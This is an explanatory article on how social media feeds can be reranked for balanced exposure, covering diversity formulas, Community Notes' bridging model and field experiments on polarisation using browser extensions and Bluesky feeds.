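Balanced exposure means that no single kind of post dominates what a user sees. A platform can aim for it by changing the order of the feed, which prompts, limits and pauses don't do. Whether a feed is balanced depends on which kinds of post the platform's engineers decide to count.

### Four kinds of balance

Engineers can balance a feed by viewpoint, by topic or by author. They can also weigh predicted engagement against other signs that a post is worth seeing, such as users' answers to surveys. A feed may be well balanced in one of these ways and poorly balanced in the others. Here are three invented feeds of 35 posts.

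| Feed | Viewpoints balanced? | Topics balanced? | Authors balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 activists from one party each post once about immigration | No | No | Yes |
| Two columnists from opposite parties argue about immigration | Yes | No | No |
| One friend posts about football, cookery, films and their own politics | No | Yes | No |

A feed of 35 insults would pass all three tests if each insult came from a different person and covered a different subject, and the people were drawn equally from both parties. Marking that feed down would require a measure of value other than engagement.

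X's published code lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts, which balances exposure only between authors. It would not change the positions of the 35 activists in the feed. Meta's *Instagram diversified notifications* (2020) discusses balancing authors, media types and topics as separate problems. Topics are the hardest to balance because software first has to work out what a photo or video is about.

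The same post uses an urn of marbles to explain how a feed becomes lopsided. A person who likes action films and comedies equally starts with one red marble and one grey. They draw a marble at random, watch a film of that kind, then put the marble back and add another of the same colour. Each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The share of red marbles eventually settles at a level that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%, so there is a one-in-five chance that one colour ends up with more than 90%. That is an odd outcome for someone with no preference, and it depends largely on luck in the first few draws. Meta overstates the problem, though, by concluding that one colour eventually takes over the urn.

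Adding a marble of the opposite colour to the one drawn moves the urn towards an even mix instead. But a feed that worked this way would keep offering action films to someone who had come to hate them. Meta's engineers recommend something in between. One option is to keep testing topics that a user has liked moderately but seldom seen, until there is enough evidence to drop them.

### Trading relevance against similarity

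The standard way to vary a list comes from search engines, where ten near-identical results are little more use than one. Carbonell (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, described a method called maximal marginal relevance. It fills the list one place at a time. The first place goes to the most relevant item, and each later place goes to the item with the highest value of

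λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

In a feed, relevance would be the engagement score. The engineers choose a value of λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula gives the ordinary ranking, and at 0 it ignores relevance and picks the post that least resembles those above. Suppose a football clip is in first place, and there are two candidates for second.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to first clip | Value at λ = 0.9 | Value at λ = 0.5 |
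|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another football clip | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.675 | −0.025 |
| A recipe | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The second football clip wins at 0.9 and the recipe wins at 0.5.

The formula does not specify λ. In *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, Lim, Sanner and Guo (2016) derived the best value for producing a list with at least n relevant items. Under some simplifying assumptions, such as that each item covers a single subtopic, it is n/(n + 1). Someone who needs one good result should therefore get a very mixed list (λ = 0.5), in case the system has misjudged what they want, while someone who wants nine should get a list ranked with λ = 0.9. People scrolling a feed usually want more than one good post, which suggests giving diversity fairly little weight.

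The measure of similarity matters at least as much as λ. Two posts that argue for and against rent control use many of the same words, so software that compares text may mark them as near-duplicates and keep only one. A ranking that balances topics can therefore make viewpoints less balanced. To avoid this, engineers would have to measure which side a post takes as well as what it is about.

Platforms use several variants. For Instagram's notifications, though not its feed, Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) gives a formula that multiplies instead of subtracting:

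final score = relevance × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification closely resembles a recent one in a given respect, such as author or format, and 0 otherwise. Each w, between 0 and 1, sets how much that kind of repetition lowers the score. If w is 0.5 for a repeated author and 0.3 for a repeated format, a second notification about the same friend's Stories keeps (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3), or 35%, of its score. Separate weights let engineers penalise repeated authors much more than repeated formats.

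Since early 2025, Pinterest's home feed has used a method from *Sliding Spectrum Decomposition for Diversified Recommendation* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021). He, He and colleagues, who work on the feed, explain that the software considers only a moving window of nearby posts. It finds the main themes in the window, lowers the scores of candidate posts whose themes have already appeared often, picks the next post and moves the window along. It judges similarity from the posts' images and text and from how users' activity links them. When Pinterest removed the diversity step, people saved more posts on the first day but fewer by the second week, so the company has a commercial reason to keep it.

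### Breaking up distressing runs

Some posts that are harmless alone may be harmful in large numbers. TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing a series of similar videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups (TikTok, 2021). In autumn 2023, YouTube introduced limits for teenagers on videos that idealise certain body types, fitness levels or weights, and on videos of intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube's stated reason is that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they repeatedly see messages about ideal standards.

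Neither company gives a formula, but Pinterest does. When a candidate belongs to a sensitive category, the software looks back through the window and adds up

penalty = Σ (1/d)

over the earlier sensitive posts, where d is how many places back each one is. Sensitive posts one and three places back give a penalty of 1 + 1/3, or 1.33, while a single one ten places back gives only 0.1. The software subtracts a multiple of this from the candidate's score. Pinterest had relied mostly on removing such posts outright, which could leave users with a worse feed when there was nothing suitable to replace them.

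Spacing out similar posts doesn't necessarily reduce how many a user sees. A rule against two sad videos in a row would still allow 20 in a feed of 40. In the audit by Jamie and colleagues, accounts that lingered on mental health videos got about 18 in 40, so a platform could follow such a rule without changing that total. To reduce it, the platform would have to cap those videos' share of the feed. In 2021 TikTok was also working on recognising when one kind of video made up most of what a person watched. TikTok's Grover and Wang later announced a button that lets users start their recommendations afresh, but someone who lingers on the same kind of video again will presumably get similar recommendations.

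### Adding surveys and quality scores

A platform can also keep its scoring formula and add terms that are not engagement:

score = Σ (wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)) + a × predicted survey answer + b × quality

The invented posts A and B from the first section scored 0.40 and 1.09 on engagement alone. Suppose the user has an 80% chance of calling A worth their time and a 10% chance of saying so about B. With the weight *a* set to 1 and no quality term, A scores 1.20 and B scores 1.19, so A now ranks just above B.

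*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the workshop mentioned earlier, where 18 experts shared what they knew about such terms. To get the survey term, a platform puts a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" under a small random sample of posts. It then trains a model on the answers to predict how every user would answer about every post. The random sample is an advantage over clicks and likes, most of which come from a small minority of users.

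Predictions of people's survey answers are weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation. Like predictions of engagement, they can still be useful across billions of posts, but no single prediction should be given much weight. Wording also matters, because people often answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. On a five-point scale, nearly everyone picks 4 or 5.

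The platform itself can exploit that sensitivity. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can try out wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used survey predictions, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found their use "far from pervasive". Companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably keener on those alternatives than most.

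A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. Google pays people to rate web pages, YouTube predicts which videos are sensationalist and which are authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Many of the workshop's participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, especially posts about politics and health. In 2021 Facebook addressed this by no longer giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, which required no new signal.

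*Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new score for depth. A language model graded about 150,000 short videos from 0, for pure mood or spectacle, to 6, for a general principle that viewers could apply elsewhere. All 13 recommendation methods tested on this collection chose videos only marginally deeper than a random selection. This doesn't support the paper's claim of a preference for shallow videos, because the methods did no worse than chance. The collection itself must be mostly shallow. The language model also graded the videos using only captions, categories and transcripts, so a silent demonstration of how to joint a chicken could count as having no depth.

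### Showing people both sides

None of these methods deals directly with political viewpoints. Garimella, Parotsidis and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing information exposure in social networks*, studied a platform that wants users to hear from both sides of an argument. Two opposing campaigns spread as people repost messages, and every link between two users has some probability of passing a message on. The platform can recruit up to k extra people to start spreading one message or the other. It aims to maximise the expected number of users who see both campaigns or neither:

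Φ = E[ |V \ (R₁ △ R₂)| ]

V is the set of all users, and R₁ and R₂ are the sets of users each campaign reaches. R₁ △ R₂ is the set of users reached by exactly one campaign, so |V \ (R₁ △ R₂)| is the number of users reached by both or neither. E is the average over the randomness in who reposts what.

A less influential recruit can balance exposure better than a more influential one. Suppose that out of 100 users, 40 have seen only the first campaign, 10 only the second, 5 both and 45 neither. The 50 who have seen both or neither count as balanced. A celebrity who shares the second campaign's message would reach 20 of the 40, but also 15 of the 45, leaving those 15 aware of only one side. The number of balanced users would rise to 55. A less famous recruit who reaches 12 of the 40 and one of the 45 would raise it from 50 to 61.

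Garimella and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is no known fast method that always finds the best recruits. Their simplest algorithm adds one recruit at a time. It picks whoever brings the missing side to the most people already reached by only one campaign, without counting the people this newly exposes to only one side. At the end it compares the result with recruiting nobody and keeps the better one. In the example it would wrongly choose the celebrity, but it always achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the best possible total.

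A feed could pursue the same goal more directly by ranking one side's posts higher for people who have seen only the other side's. Dailymotion, a video platform, introduced something like this in 2023. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, its recommender looks for videos on topics the user enjoys that express a strong or different opinion. Both approaches count what people see, regardless of how they react to it, so a user who has read one insult from each party would count as balanced.

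### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that get approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

| | Approval in camp 1 | Approval in camp 2 | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan post | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Middling post | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The posts have the same average approval. Ranking by the lower of the two camps' approval ratings puts the middling post well ahead, because a post can rank high only if neither camp dislikes it.

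A platform that promotes posts liked by opposing camps has to work out which users belong to each camp. One early project identified Democrats and Republicans on Twitter from what they said about themselves, and listed the accounts whose tweets both groups liked. Polis, a tool for public consultations, sorts participants into clusters by how they vote on statements and promotes the statements that every cluster supports.

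The best-known system does without camps. Twitter began testing Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, in January 2021. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the software decides which notes to show the public. It fits this model to all the ratings:

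predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater position × note position)

- The baseline is how readily people call notes helpful in general.
- The rater term is how generous this particular rater is.
- The note term is how helpful the note is once everything else in the formula is accounted for.
- The positions place every rater and every note on one scale that runs from negative to positive. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product raises the predicted rating, and if they are on opposite sides it lowers it.

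The software adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions come close to the real ratings, without any data on the raters' politics. Raters who consistently agree with each other end up with similar positions on the scale. Among Americans rating political notes, the scale will probably resemble the divide between the parties, but it would reflect whatever division best explained the ratings.

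### Why the note term captures agreement

The software minimises the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large numbers:

0.15 × (baseline² + rater term² + note term²) + 0.03 × (rater position² + note position²)

The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on positions, so the model attributes ratings to people's viewpoints as far as it can before attributing anything to the note's quality.

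Suppose ten people rate a note, all of them at position +1, and their ratings are 0.5 higher than the baseline and rater terms predict. They may have liked the note because it was good or because it suited their side. With the other numbers fixed, the explanation with the lowest penalty assigns about 0.42 to the note's position and only 0.08 to the note term. Now suppose five of the ten are at +1 and five at −1, and all are equally enthusiastic. Moving the note's position would improve the prediction for one group and worsen it for the other, so the note term has to take most of the 0.5. The public sees a note only if its note term is at least 0.40, so this note would be shown in the second case but not in the first.

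This also corrects for an uneven mix of raters. Volunteers choose which notes to rate, and if nine out of ten raters came from camp 1, the partisan post in the table would have a raw average of 0.82. The note term would be closer to 0.5, the approval of someone halfway between the camps.

The note term depends on approval at the halfway point between the camps, not simply on the lower of the two camps' approval rates. With equal numbers from each camp, the partisan and middling posts would therefore get about the same note term. The high threshold keeps divisive notes out. If the baseline and rater terms add up to 0.4, a note needs approval of roughly 0.8 at the halfway point. Approval can't exceed 1, so even the less enthusiastic side has to approve at a rate of at least about 0.6. The middling post also fails this test. Notes with a term of −0.08 or lower are labelled "not helpful", and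 those in between wait for more ratings.

### From notes to posts

Community Notes relies on explicit ratings of helpfulness, which ordinary posts don't get. Engagement is a poor substitute, because people from both parties may reply to a post to attack it. Ranking posts higher for drawing engagement from both parties would then reward ragebait.

CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, ranked posts by the ideological range of the people who engaged with them and the emotions the posts evoked, and demoted posts that drew toxic responses. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* included a ranking called Diverse Approval, which used a language model to judge whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". This method works for a new post that nobody has rated, but it relies on a model's estimate of each group's opinions instead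 of their actual opinions.

Another of the experiment's rankings, Uprank Bridging, scored the text of posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, regardless of how the audience reacted. The Community Notes approach is also called bridging, but it measures approval from both sides. A courteous, well-reasoned case for banning abortion would score well under Uprank Bridging but might get very little approval from supporters of abortion rights.

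### Who decides, and who loses out

Someone has to decide which sides a feed should balance. Two parties are a natural choice in the United States but a poor one in a country with seven. Learning users' positions from data avoids having to declare sides, but the Birdwatch model has only one scale, so it can't represent a country divided by both class and religion. Wojcik and colleagues used one scale because a second barely improved the predictions and made the results harder to interpret. They expected to add more as the number of contributors grew.

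Balance can also mislead readers. Garimella's measure would count it as a success if everyone who had read that vaccines are safe also read that they are not. In one of the paper's examples, the platform spreads two high-quality articles that present each side's arguments fairly, but whoever picks the articles must then make the difficult judgement. Bridging-based ranking is less exposed to this objection because it doesn't promise each side equal space, but it will still reject a true claim that one side refuses to accept, and may pass an error that both sides share. Large groups might rate a misleading note as helpful if it fitted their beliefs, so Wojcik's team ran separate surveys to test whether notes improved readers' understanding, which the formula can't check.

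A ranking that requires broad approval would bury minority views, such as those of the early campaigners for almost any reform, who please few people on either side. A platform can reduce this effect by making approval across sides one of many terms in the score, or by applying it to only some posts. Diverse Approval replaced only posts about political and social issues, which spared personal posts but not the kind that small groups use to make their case.

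The complaint that bridging produces bland feeds is partly right about the simplest version, which ranks each post by its approval from the side that likes it less. This puts a post with 0.5 approval from both sides above one with 0.95 from one side and 0.45 from the other, although far more people like the second. A platform could instead require a minimum level of approval from each side and rank the posts that pass by engagement. Asking whether both sides would find a post interesting, as Diverse Approval did, also screens out posts that are merely inoffensive.

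### Gaming and backlash

People have a reason to fake any signal that affects ranking. Attendees at the workshop heard that users report and block posts strategically, to push down content they don't want others to see. In response, some platforms cap the effect of such signals or give each user a trust score. Bridging makes cheating harder, because a hundred friends who vote alike have little effect unless someone from the other side agrees. But a group could still rate notes as its opponents do until the software classified its members with them, then start approving its own side's notes.

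As a partial defence, Birdwatch fits its model twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. The check uses only ratings made before a note had a verdict or the ratings were public, so that nobody could earn trust by copying. These filters removed roughly half of the raters. They also remove honest dissenters, because raters are judged by whether they agree with the model's provisional verdicts.

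The most troubling objection to balanced exposure is that seeing the other side's views may make people hold their own more strongly. In an experiment published in 2018, Chris Bail and his colleagues paid Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted politicians, commentators and organisations from the other side. Republicans became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but chance could explain that shift.

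The result is evidence against the idea that exposure alone brings people together, but it doesn't show that backlash is inevitable. The experiment measured political opinions, which can harden without any rise in hostility. The bot also delivered messages from prominent partisans, many of whom were presumably writing for their own supporters. The Facebook trial by Nyhan and colleagues showed people more posts from opposing sources but detected no change in attitudes in either direction.

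According to Wojcik and colleagues, Bail's finding helped inspire interest in bridging. A bridging system also shows people posts from the other side, but it picks ones their own side tends to approve of. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* included a bolder version called Challenging Stereotypes, which recommended posts in which liberals take positions usually associated with conservatives, and vice versa. The theory is that people are more willing to consider an opposing idea when it comes from someone they already find credible.

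## Field tests of re-ranked feeds

Testing a new ranking on people's real feeds generally requires the platform's cooperation, which is rare, according to Tucker and Allen (2025) in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*. A browser extension avoids the need for cooperation because it can change a feed after the posts leave the company's servers and before they appear on the screen.

### How an extension reorders a feed

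The best-known experiment of this kind ran on X in 2024. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published the results in Science, and their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), explains how the software worked:

1. The user opened the For You feed, and X's server sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them adverts.
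2. The extension caught the batch before the page could display it, and sent it to the researchers' server.
3. A small, fast model picked out the political posts.
4. A large language model scored those posts for hostility.
5. The server reordered the batch and returned it, and X's page displayed it as usual.

Sending posts out for re-ranking added about three seconds the first time someone opened the feed. The control group's posts were also sent out but came back in their original order, so both groups had the same wait.

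An extension can only reorder the posts the platform sends. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide by the same team, warns that outsiders have less and less access to a user's "inventory", meaning all the posts the platform considered showing. Researchers who want to add posts have to collect them elsewhere.

The method also leaves out much of what a platform-wide change would affect. It doesn't reach phone apps, where most people do most of their scrolling, and participants' friends keep their old feeds. People who write posts have no reason to change what they write, either. For example, a politician who gains followers by insulting opponents loses almost nothing when a thousand people with an extension stop seeing the insults.

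### Moving hostile posts down or up

Piccardi and colleagues looked for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with opponents
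- biased judgement of politicised facts

They counted a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. By this measure, about a third of the political posts in participants' feeds were hostile, making up about a tenth of all posts.

The participants were American Democrats and Republicans, recruited in July and August 2024. The team turned away people whose feeds were less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened. The study lasted ten days, but the extension changed feeds only for the last seven. It consisted of two separate experiments, each with its own control group, and 1,256 people completed it.

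In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down by

position × number of hostile attitudes × 10

places. A post in third place that expressed five of the attitudes would drop 150 places, which is about as many posts as the average participant saw in a day. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) emphasises that the tool removed nothing, but few people scrolled far enough to find the demoted posts, and exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%. In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. Exposure rose by 23%.

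| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the study | +2.1 degrees (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0–100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |
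| Anger and sadness, the day after the study | No significant change | No significant change |

The thermometer results from the final survey are only just significant, and the true effects could be from almost nothing to more than four degrees. But the two experiments had different participants, and both results were in the predicted direction. Their combined p-value is about 0.003. Participants' expectations probably don't explain the results, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X and others guessed at changes the team had not made. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

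The answers given within the feed should be interpreted more cautiously. In the first experiment, the control group saw the survey question directly below a hostile post, while the treated group saw it without that post above it. The question therefore partly measured how people feel seconds after reading a hostile post. The effect on emotions seems to have been brief, since it had disappeared by the final survey.

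The two experiments had effects of about the same size, which is odd because the first moved an average of 85 hostile posts a day down the feed and the second added only 11. The added posts may have had a stronger effect, since the team picked them from the 100 most hostile ones available. It is also possible that the first few hostile posts of the day cause most of the harm. The intervals are too wide to tell.

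Quattrociocchi argues that the experiment helps explain the earlier mixed results, because changing the ideological balance of a feed often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. This explanation fits the Facebook trial that cut like-minded posts, but fits less well with Meta's chronological feed, which almost halved uncivil posts without detectably changing polarisation. Quattrociocchi also warns against generalising the size of the effect, because the experiment used heavily political feeds in a heated election year.

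It is unclear how much engagement fell when hostile posts were ranked lower. The preprint reports no significant change in time on X, visits, likes or reposts. However, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real fall of that size, about a sixth. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the version in Science found that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

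### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* reports a much larger and longer trial, led by Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley. His team held a competition for new ranking algorithms, or "rankers", and tested three of the entries. They also tested two of their own, built on text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped pay for that part of the trial. The extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X.

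| Ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, curiosity, respect, shared interests or personal stories |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the posts with politically surprising ones, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California |
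| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of the left, centre and right, matched to the user's interests, up to 15% of the feed |

The two Jigsaw rankers made large changes, moving the average post about 15 places in a list of 50. The second one ordered posts by

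score = bridging − ½ × manipulation − ½ × toxicity

where each term is an average of several classifiers' scores. Suppose a furious but well-argued post scores 0.7 for bridging, 0.5 for manipulation and 0.6 for toxicity, while a milder one scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. Uprank Bridging would put the furious post first, by 0.7 to 0.6. With the penalties, it would lose by 0.15 to 0.50.

### Who stayed in the trial

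Recruitment was expensive and wasteful. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 completed the first questionnaire and kept the extension for at least a week. The follow-up survey before the November election got 5,700 responses, and the one before the January inauguration got 3,739. Just over half of the 9,386 answered at least one follow-up. Participants were to get $5 for each follow-up survey, and the team thinks confusion about when they would be paid may have led many to uninstall the extension early.

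Early dropout can't have biased the comparison between groups, because the extension didn't change anyone's feed for at least the first 14 days. Later dropout could have, but treated and control participants answered the follow-up surveys at almost the same rate. Dropout mainly made the estimates less precise, since the plan had allowed for as many as 12,000 people in the final survey.

The trial ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025, but participants had used the new feeds for less time than that when they were surveyed. The Jigsaw rankers started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. As a result, some people had used a changed Facebook feed for little more than a week when they answered the pre-election survey. By the January survey, participants had been using the new feeds for about three or four months.

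### What changed, and for which ranker

As planned, the team pooled the five rankers and compared them with the control group, because each ranker alone had too few users to detect a small effect reliably. Polarisation fell by 0.027 SD (95% interval about 0.003 to 0.05). This measure combines the thermometer gap with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. The gap itself fell by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but that result is significant only at the 10% level.

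About half of the improvement came from people warming to the other side, and the rest from their cooling towards their own. If the thermometer ratings followed the same pattern, warmth towards opponents rose by about 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect in Piccardi's first experiment. Feeling cooler towards one's own party counts as lower polarisation, but few people would call it a success if nothing else changed. More encouragingly, general trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

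| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
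| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Polarisation fell with every ranker, but the fall was statistically significant for only two. Those two did not necessarily work better than the others, because the differences between rankers could be due to chance. Results for the two Jigsaw rankers suggest that demoting outrage may reduce polarisation more than promoting courtesy does, but the trial did not establish this.

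The effect may depend on X. When the team excluded everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. When they excluded only people who had used it for more than five minutes a week, the fall returned to 0.027 SD. Chance could easily produce this pattern in samples of this size.

Participants' reports of their experience got slightly worse. They reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content that was bad for the world. The decline in experience would still be significant after a simple correction for the study's ten main outcomes, but the fall in polarisation would not. That correction may be too strict for the polarisation result, since four of the five rankers were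 designed to reduce polarisation.

Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of the decline. The team suggests that news can be depressing, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that these rankers may have displaced posts people valued. Displacement is a weak explanation, because Add News deleted nothing and Diverse Approval replaced political posts without measurably worsening anyone's experience. Add News also did not make people better informed, as its users were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from altered ones.

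The rankers had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimate is fairly precise, at −0.003 SD with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.03, so any improvement was probably smaller than the one from leaving Facebook in 2020. The rankers also didn't significantly affect empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much opponents support it.

### Turning down the loudest accounts on Bluesky

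Bluesky, which resembles X, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can choose. Researchers don't need an extension, and they can draw on all the platform's public posts. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) used this to test three feeds. It was a Registered Report, so Nature's referees reviewed the plan before the experiment began.

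Brady, Doyle and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned each of them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third used a ranker called "diversified extremity", which aims to stop a few extreme users from dominating the feed. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, this ranker demotes "super-posters" and makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

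In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady describes the ranker as making no "top-down decision about content itself". This is hard to reconcile with Northwestern's description, or with the paper's supplementary material, which describes filtering posts by toxicity and constructiveness. The ranker doesn't balance political viewpoints, but it does filter by tone. Part of the fall in toxicity therefore came directly from the filter, so the result can't show how much toxicity would fall from making super-posters less prominent alone.

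The engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political posts most. Compared with the chronological feed, it increased them by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern University. Kellogg Insight reports a 57% post-election increase for political posts. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed throughout.

The team also asked people each week what they thought others in their network believed. Those with the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They also misjudged how acceptable others found toxic posts, but in an unexpected direction. Brady's earlier work had suggested that people who see a lot of abuse would come to think others approve of it. Instead, as Kellogg Insight reports, they thought their network was less tolerant of it than it was. Brady suspects that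 they noticed the arguments that follow an abusive post and took them as a sign of disapproval. (A quotation in Northwestern University's article gives the opposite direction, but that would not have been a surprise.)

People with the diversified feed judged the acceptability of toxic posts more accurately. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. However, judging other people's hostility more accurately does not necessarily mean feeling less hostile oneself. Bluesky's users lean left, so many participants would have encountered few supporters of the other party there.

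The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts, so there was little behaviour to change. Brady's explanation is that small groups do most of the posting and responding, and engagement-based ranking then shows their posts to everyone else.

### Comparing the effects

In 2021 the economist Ro'ee Levy published a trial in which Facebook users manually subscribed to news outlets from the opposing side. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, this reduced polarisation by 0.96 degrees, or 0.03 SD. Bail's Twitter bot caused a backlash among Republicans, but the two results are compatible because Bail's experiment measured opinions rather than warmth.

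The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a 2026 experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues, in which simple changes to how an algorithm selected posts affected what participants came to believe. The alternatives to engagement-based ranking could make beliefs both more accurate and less polarised. Looking at accuracy as well as polarisation matters for bridging-based ranking, which could in principle lead people to agree on something false. Because this was a controlled experiment, it is better evidence that the choice of ranking can matter than of how much it matters in an everyday feed full of unrelated posts.

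| Experiment | Setting | Change tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 7 days | Hostile posts moved down | Warmth towards the other party +2.1 degrees |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 7 days | Hostile posts added | Warmth towards the other party −2.5 degrees |
| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Facebook, Reddit and X, up to about 4 months before the last survey | Five rankers, pooled | Gap between the parties −1.5 degrees; combined index −0.027 SD |
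| Levy | Facebook | Subscribing to opposing news outlets | Polarisation −0.96 degrees, or 0.03 SD |
| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky, 8 weeks | Diversified feed instead of engagement feed | Less toxic content, more accurate view of norms, more enjoyment after the election |
| Burton and colleagues | Controlled experiment | Alternatives to engagement-based ranking | More accurate and less polarised beliefs |

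The rankers had small but consistent effects on thermometer ratings. They narrowed the gap between participants' ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees, less than 4% of the initial gap of about 40 degrees. Researchers often compare these results with the long-term trend. The gap among Americans has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the trend is slow.

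### Do the effects last?

One-off attempts to reduce polarisation, such as videos and conversations with opponents, shift the feeling thermometer by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray argues that an algorithmic change has "permanent, and potentially compounding" effects because the new ranking can run indefinitely.

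A weaker version of this claim has some support. The trial ran long enough for novelty to fade, and users reportedly take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But the 0.027 SD figure combines the surveys from before the election and before the inauguration, and most of the answers came from the earlier survey, so it can't show that the effect in January was as large as in November, let alone larger. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the study ended, so their results provide little evidence about the following month.

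An effect that continues while the ranking runs may still end when it stops, and neither extension study followed people for months after their normal feeds returned. Switching on X's algorithm seems to have had lasting effects because people followed new accounts while it was on. A ranker that introduces people to reliable news outlets might have lasting effects in the same way, but only if people choose to follow those outlets. A ranker that only reorders posts wouldn't change which accounts people follow.

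### Would a whole platform do better?

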